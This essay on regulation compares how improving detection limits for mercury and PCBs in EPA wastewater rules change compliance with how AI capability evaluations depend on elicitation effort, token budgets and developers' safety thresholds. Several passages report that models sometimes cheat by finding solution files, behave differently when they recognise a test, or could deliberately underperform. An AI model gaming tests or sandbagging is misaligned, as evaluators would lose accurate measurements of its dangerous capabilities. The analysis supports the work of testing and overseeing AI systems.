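The fixed methods for measuring mercury had become too insensitive to enforce the limits. In 1974 the EPA approved two methods for measuring mercury in wastewater down to 200 ppt. Its 1995 standards for the Great Lakes allowed only 1.3 ppt, to protect wildlife that eats contaminated fish. Method 1631, which the agency approved in 1999, could measure 0.5 ppt, making it 400 times as sensitive as the older methods.

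A factory discharging 20 ppt could have reported "not detected" for years, until the new method showed that its discharge was 15 times the Great Lakes standard. GAO reported in 2005 that many plants around the lakes had discovered through the new method that they exceeded the standard. Officials in Michigan knew of only one plant that could meet it.

This resembles the vanishing zero, but the standard stayed at 1.3 ppt when the new test was introduced. The old "not detected" results had never shown that plants met the standard. They showed only that the water contained less than 200 ppt, as Hanlon (2007) told the EPA's regional offices in *Analytical Methods for Mercury in National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Permits*.

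State and federal officials decided that no affordable treatment could reduce mercury to 1.3 ppt. States didn't want to issue permits that plants would immediately violate, so they granted variances, which let a plant exceed the standard for up to five years at a time. Maurer (2008), in *Great Lakes Initiative*, told Congress that the number of Great Lakes permits with mercury limits had risen from 185 in May 2005 to 292 in November 2007. By then 155 variances were in force. Michigan had 136 permits with mercury limits and 136 variances.

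Nobody knew whether the plants were discharging less mercury as a result, because the EPA had not collected the data. Even a large reduction would have done little for the lakes as a whole, since over 80% of their mercury probably came from the air, much of it from coal-fired power plants and incinerators. A reduction could have mattered more near a discharge pipe, where mercury can build up in fish.

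For other pollutants, the tests remained too insensitive. In 2005 the approved methods could detect PCBs only at concentrations about 65,000 times the Great Lakes standard or higher. Officials in Minnesota told GAO that a better method might show that PCBs were as much of a problem as mercury.

### "Sufficiently sensitive"

The 1974 mercury methods stayed on the approved list beside the new one, so a plant applying for a permit could still choose a test that would find nothing. Hanlon's memo told officials to treat most such applications as incomplete. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES)* (2014) turned this approach into a binding rule for chemical pollutants generally. An approved method is now "sufficiently sensitive" if it meets any one of these conditions:

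- It can measure down to the permit limit or the water-quality standard.
- In a permit application, it can't measure that low, but the discharge contains enough of the pollutant for the method to measure it anyway.
- It is the most sensitive method that the EPA has approved for that pollutant.

If the standard for mercury is 12 ppt, for example, a plant can use a method that measures down to 5 ppt and doesn't need Method 1631. If the standard is 2 ppt, the 5 ppt method is good enough for an application only if it finds measurable mercury. A result of "not detected" would not show whether the water met the standard, since it could contain 1 ppt or 4 ppt. The rule requires the best approved method only when no approved method can measure down to the standard.

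Some commenters objected that sensitivity shouldn't be the only test of a method, because accuracy and the ability to tell one chemical from another matter too. The EPA answered that it had already checked these qualities before approving a method. It also let permit writers accept a less sensitive method if a plant could show that its wastewater interfered with the more sensitive one.

The rule treats limits of "no detect" separately. Some permits contain such a limit because a treatment process had reduced a pollutant below what laboratories could then measure. The EPA considers it right to check with a newer test if the process eliminates the pollutant completely, but the permit writer may keep using the old test if the process leaves a trace that only the newer one can find. Otherwise, a plant running the treatment that the limit was based on could violate its permit. This directly addresses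 the vanishing zero, but it depends on someone having recorded why the limit was set at "no detect".

### Five ways to write the rule

| Design | Who decides when strictness changes | Predictability and trend data | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detection counts (most steroids in sport) | Laboratories, when they buy better instruments | Poor: positives can rise while the amounts stay the same | Anything below the laboratory's current reach |
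| A named method (oil and grease) | The agency, when it replaces the method | Good until the method changes | Harm that the method can't detect |
| The best available method | Whoever develops a better method | Poor: each new method can break the series | Least, but it may catch amounts that don't matter |
| A numerical limit with any adequate method (mercury) | The agency, when it changes the number | Good if the methods agree with one another | Harm below the limit, and violations if no method can measure that low |
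| A sensitivity derived from risk (carcinogenic animal drugs) | The agency, when it revises the risk estimate or approves a new test | Fairly good between revisions | Risks that the calculation underestimates |

Real rules often combine these designs. The EPA, for example, took its numerical limit for PFOA from the practical quantitation level.

A numerical limit is usually the best choice for a definite substance if scientists know roughly how much is harmful and laboratories can measure that amount. It doesn't suit a quantity defined by its measurement method, because a rule allowing "any adequate method" would let two laboratories measure different things. If nobody knows a safe dose, a regulator can't choose a number on health grounds and has to use a risk estimate or a limit based on what laboratories can measure.

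### Who gains from an insensitive test

When a rule treats any detection as a violation, a company with contamination to hide benefits from using the least sensitive test regulators will accept. If companies choose their own laboratories, a laboratory with old instruments may even attract customers. A numerical limit creates the same incentive if some of the approved tests can't measure levels that low, as happened with mercury.

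One remedy, which the FDA uses for packaging chemicals, is to treat "not detected" as if the sample contained the most the test could have missed. For mercury, with a limit of 12 ppt, a "not detected" result from the 1974 method would count as 200 ppt and fail. A company with clean water would have good reason to pay for the better test. But this works only where a good enough test exists. None existed for PCBs in 2005, so every plant around the Great Lakes would have failed, including those that discharged none.

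A fixed method creates a different problem, because it gives companies no reason to look for anything the method can't find. If EU law had recognized only the test for nitrofuran drugs themselves, the breakdown products that chemists later found in shrimp would have had no legal effect. The agency has little incentive to look either, since a better method may reveal violations that it can't fix, as states found with mercury. A numerical standard set below what laboratories can measure counteracts this by making the lack of a test obvious. When the EPA wrote the Great Lakes standards, it expected chemists to develop more sensitive methods eventually.

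### When to fix the method and when to improve it

The main argument for a fixed method is that people can't plan around a rule whose meaning keeps changing. Arthur Flemming wrote in his 1960 letter to Congress, which the Office of Legal Counsel reprinted, that naming the tests for animal drugs would give industry, laboratories and inspectors a "common understanding" of what counted as a residue. A fixed method also keeps old and new results comparable, just as a fixed token budget (the amount of text an AI model may read and produce on a task) helps compare models over time.

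The argument for fixing the method is decisive when the method defines the quantity being measured, and very strong when the purpose is to follow a trend. It is also strong when the existing test can already detect any amount that matters, because a better test would add violations without protecting anyone. It is weak when nobody has shown that amounts too small for the test to detect are safe, as with DES.

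The argument for using the best available method is that a test that can't detect a dangerous amount gives false reassurance, and people may act on it. A consistent series of "not detected" results doesn't help a mother who eats fish from the lake. This argument should prevail when serious harm is plausible below the old test's detection limit, especially if someone can reduce the exposure once they know about it. It is weaker when they can't, as with much of the mercury in wastewater, but a better test can still show which sources are worth tackling first.

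A regulator can also use both, by enforcing the limit with a fixed method and investigating with the most sensitive one. It then uses the fixed method to identify violations and the more sensitive results to decide whether the rule needs to change. The drawback is that the public may mistake the second set of figures for violations. The regulator also has to act on those figures for them to affect anyone's exposure.

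## How measured AI capability depends on the effort put into the test

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have to decide how hard to try, much as regulators have to decide how sensitive a residue test should be. A model that fails a task after reading and writing 2 million tokens (usually words or parts of words) may solve it after 50 million. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models. According to its *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, letting models use more tokens raised AISI's estimate of the longest hacking task the best models could handle from about 2 hours to 14.

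### What the tests involve

Most of these tests check for abilities that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three common approaches. Testers can compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe. They can check for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Or they can simulate much of an attack, for example by having novices attempt a safe version of the steps with and without the model's help. Developers use the results when deciding on safeguards under their safety frameworks.

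Hacking is one of the easier abilities to test automatically. In a "capture the flag" task, testers hide a piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. AISI also builds simulated company networks. In one of these, The Last Ones, the model has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

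Elicitation, which AISI calls "part science, part craft", is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists several techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. They can also train it further on similar tasks. A program called a scaffold often runs the model in a loop, so it can try an attack, read the error message and try again.

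### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Solving a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that budget, so a model's score is a lower bound on its ability. Similarly, "not detected" on a residue test doesn't mean "absent". A chemist can state how much of the substance the test could have missed, but an AI tester usually can't give a comparable figure, because nobody knows how much difference an untried prompt or tool would make.

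A more sensitive instrument finds chloramphenicol that was already in the shrimp, so people who eat the shrimp are no worse off than before. But when a larger token budget reveals an ability in a model, an attacker can buy the same budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, puts the average cost of an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens at around $10, and the maximum at under $60. Almost anyone who can access the model without its safeguards can therefore afford to use an ability that appears only at that budget.

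Scores can also be too high, so a score is a lower bound on capability only if the successes are genuine. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, the prompts may work only on those tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and reporting results only on the other 20–30%. It also warns that models sometimes cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test system.

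### What improvements after training are worth

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the effect of elicitation. Davidson and colleagues estimated a "compute-equivalent gain" for each technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves a model's performance as much as using five times the computing in training would. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure. They suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

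Those figures describe models that are now long out of date. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that this improves scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training computing would. Longer reasoning can also partly replace training. On one set of difficult science questions, models trained with a tenth of the computing needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the more heavily trained models reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25. However, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at every token budget.

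### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI's main technical paper on the subject, reports results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The models are from Anthropic and OpenAI and date from April 2025 to April 2026. The researchers tested six of them on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and general expert knowledge. For the two cyber benchmarks, they reused earlier results from an overlapping group of models.

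Each model got far more tokens than usual and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. When its context window filled up, it replaced the older material with a summary. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model was told whether each answer was correct, while in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved. The researchers ran each task five times under each condition. They deliberately kept their elicitation methods simple, so more elaborate ones might get better results.

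| Benchmark | Tasks used | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
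| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 tasks. The software gains look small because testers already use large budgets for software tasks. In AISI's July post, which starts from a lower budget, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks (with a limit of 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam). So most of the improvement in software comes within the range of budgets that testers already use, and a score means little unless they state their budget. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 didn't state a token budget.

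Allowing the model to submit more than one answer also raised scores, by amounts ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 when it wasn't. A hacker gets this kind of feedback because an attack either works or fails, but someone with an open scientific question usually doesn't, so the 9-point gain is a better guide to what the model could do for them.

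### Why hacking scores keep rising

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million. AISI's March study with the security company Irregular found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a judgement about whether it is dangerous. If each doubling added the same amount in that example, it would add 5.4 points. The model would reach 35% at 100 million tokens but would need about 650 million to reach 50%.

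The steady rise probably comes from the mix of tasks. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, with millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Each increase in the token budget therefore makes it possible for models to solve another group of longer tasks. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

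Many short attempts can't always replace a long one. Twenty-five attempts at 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt at 50 million. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time. But a 5% success rate can also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, so repeating the attempts adds nothing. Real tasks seem closer to the second case. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies fairly little from run to run, so an attempt that stops well short of that number will nearly always fail.

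The best way to use the tokens can also change with the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared methods on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, producing several solutions and keeping the best one solved 80% of the tasks, while revising work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the first method solved 78% and the second 93%. The advantage of revising may shrink at much larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that several AI agents at first gained more from continuing to work than they would have from independent fresh attempts, but gained less as the budget grew.

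### Where more computing did not help

On HealthBench, the models write replies to medical questions, and another AI model grades the replies against a checklist written by doctors. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. The HealthBench results fit that explanation, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that the models may lack the medical knowledge, or that the grader or the scaffold may be lowering the scores.

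Extra attempts did help on HealthBench, where the researchers counted a reply as a success if it scored above the median. Dividing the same total number of tokens among ten separate runs instead of one raised the chance of at least one success from 50% to 78%. But this counts only the best reply. Within a run, models often gave a good reply and then a worse one, so a patient who read only the last reply would miss much of the benefit.

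### Time horizons

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes is how long the work takes a human expert, and the model may take more or less time.

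AISI reported in July that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If horizons doubled every four months at the lower budget, for example, they would double every two and a half months at the higher one. Over a year, they would grow 28-fold instead of eightfold.

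The figure of 14 hours is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI also wrote then that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. Its July estimates use a "penalised" fit, which keeps the estimate finite when a model solves nearly everything, but the result depends partly on how strong a penalty the statistician chooses.

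### Why AISI keeps a low cap

In May, AISI still used the cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend, which showed time horizons doubling every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. The cap keeps results comparable over time and scores low enough to tell models apart. METR (2026), a research non-profit that also measures time horizons, likewise notes that fixing the spending can separate models that would all score near the maximum if more were spent.

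The cap solved this second problem only briefly. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

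The EPA has a similar reason for keeping its filter method for fine particles, even though the filter misses some of them. But a fixed token cap is less reliable for following a trend if it hides more of each new generation's ability. The capped figures show how quickly models are improving with 2.5 million tokens, but they probably understate how quickly the danger from a well-funded attacker is growing. Large token budgets are also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI ability has fallen about 73-fold a year, though the rate varied greatly with the score.

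McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against tokens and comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. This costs more than running a single test, and METR notes that one score is enough if the curve flattens at a reasonable level of spending. AISI now tests the most advanced models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result.

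### Costs, noise and uncooperative models

The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues describe requires five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. If each run cost $10, roughly AISI's March average for cyber tasks with the same token limit, the 535 runs would cost about $5,000. A government institute can easily afford that for one model, but the money covers only one combination of prompt, tools and scaffold. Longer tasks cost far more. In one test where models have to rebuild existing software from scratch, a model used up to a billion tokens.

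Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using only 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. But new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict from such limited data. A small test may therefore show that a model is better than its predecessor without showing whether it can now do something dangerous.

A few runs can also miss a capability by chance. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all five attempts 77% of the time. Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and the expected number of successes in 59 attempts is about three. Currie's limit for detecting a radioactive source with no background was also three expected counts.

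Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a model could deliberately underperform. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to report any signs that a model has recognised the test, but a model may do so without mentioning it. A larger token budget doesn't correct for this, so even when scores stop rising as the budget grows, they may understate what the model can do.

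## What an AI capability threshold commits a developer to when tests improve

A model can pass a developer's safety tests in January and fail them in June because testers have found better ways to reveal what it can do. The developer's obligations then depend on its safety framework. Most frameworks contain if-then commitments, under which the developer will apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers specify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon.

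OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new ones. Both definitions describe what a model can do, without mentioning a test. A better test therefore doesn't change the threshold, but it can show that a model has already crossed it. By contrast, the limit under a ban on any detectable residue depends on how sensitive the test is.

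### How hard the testers must try

Anthropic has changed its testing rules several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a history of the changes. The first version, from September 2023, came closest to prescribing a fixed method. It named tests in advance, set aside 1% of computing for elicitation and required a sixfold safety buffer between a model that passed and the danger level. It also required Anthropic to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing, so a developer that triples both its computing and the efficiency of its algorithms has scaled up ninefold.

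The buffer and the retesting rule worked together. If a model would need seven times as much computing to reach the danger level, it is just outside the buffer and passes. After a fourfold scale-up, it would need less than twice as much, and the next test should give a warning. The three-month rule covered better prompts, tools and extra training, which can make a model more capable without much more computing.

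In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months of such improvements and dropped both the 1% figure and the buffer. It had found that specific methods could become outdated and that nobody yet knew how large a buffer should be. Testers now had to match the "expected efforts of potential adversaries", and the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

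The first year also showed that detailed rules don't guarantee good tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. One set of tests was not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

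OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and the European Union's code of practice don't set a fixed testing method either. In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI tells testers to approximate what a capable attacker could get from the model, using the best scaffolds available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound and calls for reassessment as techniques improve. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework gives no details of the tests.

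The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for tests that give a warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. Testers give the model the kinds of scaffolding and tools that people are likely to use with it. The first version, from 2024, set a goal of running new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is the most demanding. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the attackers relevant to each risk could do.

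| Text | Fixes a method? | How hard testers must try |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Partly | 1% of computing, with a sixfold buffer |
| Anthropic, 2024 | No | As hard as potential attackers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No | "Significant effort" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No | Best available scaffolds, to approximate a capable attacker |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No | Scaffolds and tools likely in real use |
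| EU code, 2025 | No | State of the art, and at least as hard as relevant attackers |

The best elicitation and a realistic attacker's elicitation can give very different results. Suppose a laboratory's specialists train a model further and get it to complete 60% of the steps in a simulated attack, while an amateur with public tools gets it to complete 25%. The 25% figure is a better guide to the danger from amateurs today. But people may use the model for years, so a developer that tests against realistic attackers also has to predict what tools those attackers will have in that time.

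### "Cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifier programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

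Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would be a zero-tolerance standard for doubt. No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so every model would need the safeguards. In practice Anthropic had cleared its earlier models because they seemed far enough from the threshold. The rule works more like a required margin, as an invented example shows. Suppose the danger level corresponds to solving 50% of a set of tasks:

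| | Best score so far | Most that untried methods might add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first tests | 30% | 25 points | Can't rule out |
| Model A, after better elicitation | 38% | 8 points | Ruled out |
| Model B, after better elicitation | 45% | 8 points | Can't rule out |

Better elicitation raised model A's score but also reduced how much capability the tests could have missed, so the developer could clear the model. A more sensitive residue test, by contrast, can only condemn a food that has already passed. The AI threshold is closer to the FDA's rule for packaging chemicals, which treats "not detected" as if the food contained the most that the test could have missed. Both rules give a company a reason to test well. The weakness of the AI rule is that the developer has to estimate the figures in the table's third column itself and has a commercial interest in low ones.

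OpenAI reached a similar verdict on a model called Astra. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 1) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps. The early doubt was justified, but one case can't show how often such doubts are false alarms.

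OpenAI had defined this threshold, but according to the 2025 commentary, its framework had not yet specified what should follow when a model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came near the threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A developer that writes its response when a model is already near the threshold has to do so under commercial pressure, which an if-then commitment is meant to avoid.

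A developer can also change a response it has already specified. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier. A similar last-minute change would be much harder under US drinking-water law, which requires each revision of a standard to maintain or increase protection.

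### Version 3 and the threshold for AI research

By February 2026 Anthropic was having trouble applying another threshold, for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one that crossing the threshold would have required.

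Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In earlier versions, it had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The new version also replaces lists of required safeguards for future models with a requirement for "a strong argument" that the risk is low.

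The current text no longer requires testers to match attackers' efforts. It commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months on all the models it has released, so old models still come up for review as elicitation improves. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its own response is good enough.

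A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automated research is a plausible major cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year.

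In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose growth would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, but stays at ninefold with it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because two threefold increases in a row make a ninefold increase, but the observed pace hasn't changed. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway progress, and it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

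METR, which had access to confidential data, disagreed with part of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An importer who disputes a residue test can ask a second laboratory to analyse the shrimp, but outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

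On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed, so a better test of Mythos 5.2 could not by itself have settled whether Anthropic had met it.

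When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must have an outside expert review the full version of its risk report if the report leaves out important information. Anthropic has also promised to log all critical AI development and search the logs for problems. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers is only a recommendation for the industry. Later in November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy leaves the company free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

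### Thresholds in training compute

Legislators have mostly relied on a simpler measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define the most advanced models. Developers can calculate this number without eliciting the model's capabilities, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test.

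But training compute is only a proxy for ability, and a fixed number becomes laxer as algorithms improve. Suppose an ability requires 10^26 operations today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year:

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | At the limit | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
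| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

A fixed compute threshold becomes more permissive as algorithms improve, which is the reverse of the vanishing zero. At this hypothetical rate, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of progress. The AI Act addresses this by letting the European Commission change the threshold to account for such improvements.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that this undermined proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" could still leave out the largest models, such as Mythos. A threshold of 10^26 operations may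 therefore still catch the most capable model while missing others that would have led the field a few months earlier.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the law's training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, though a lower threshold would also cover smaller rivals.

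Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss has an advantage over counting operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But it doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 to 149.

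A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned might bring its own risks. Anthropic proposes to combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. This approach brings back the problems of elicitation. Compute is still useful for deciding which models need those tests, much as the EPA uses low readings of PFOA to decide how often a utility must test its water.

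### Where the comparison with residues breaks down

The comparison between capability thresholds and residue limits, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes, fits best when a better test reveals an ability that attackers can't yet use. Suppose a model completes 20% of the steps in a simulated attack, and the developer's staff raise this to 45% with extra training that outsiders can't carry out. As with a newly detected trace of chloramphenicol, the finding doesn't put anyone in more danger. The finding would matter if someone stole the weights or found a prompt with the same effect as the training.

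If the improvement comes from a scaffold someone publishes online, the comparison fails, because attackers can copy the scaffold just as they can buy a larger token budget. A developer that tightens its safeguards in response isn't overreacting to a better instrument. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on a model Anthropic released in 2024, makes part of this argument when it says that users with more time and later techniques may draw out dangerous abilities that an evaluator with limited access missed.

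Capability thresholds also aren't set at zero. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons requires a model to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them. A model that correctly answers a few chemistry questions doesn't cross it, however sensitive the test. In this respect the thresholds resemble the FDA's limits for carcinogenic animal drugs, which start from a level of risk. The FDA can convert its limit into parts per billion, but "significantly help" has no unit. Better tests can measure how much a model helps novices, but someone still has to decide how much help is significant.

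The most serious difference is in what a developer can do after a late discovery. The developer can add classifiers to a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, but if it has published the weights, it can't recall people's copies, and they can remove any safeguards built into them. An if-then commitment is then of little use, because by the time the developer learns that the condition has been met, it can no longer do what it promised.

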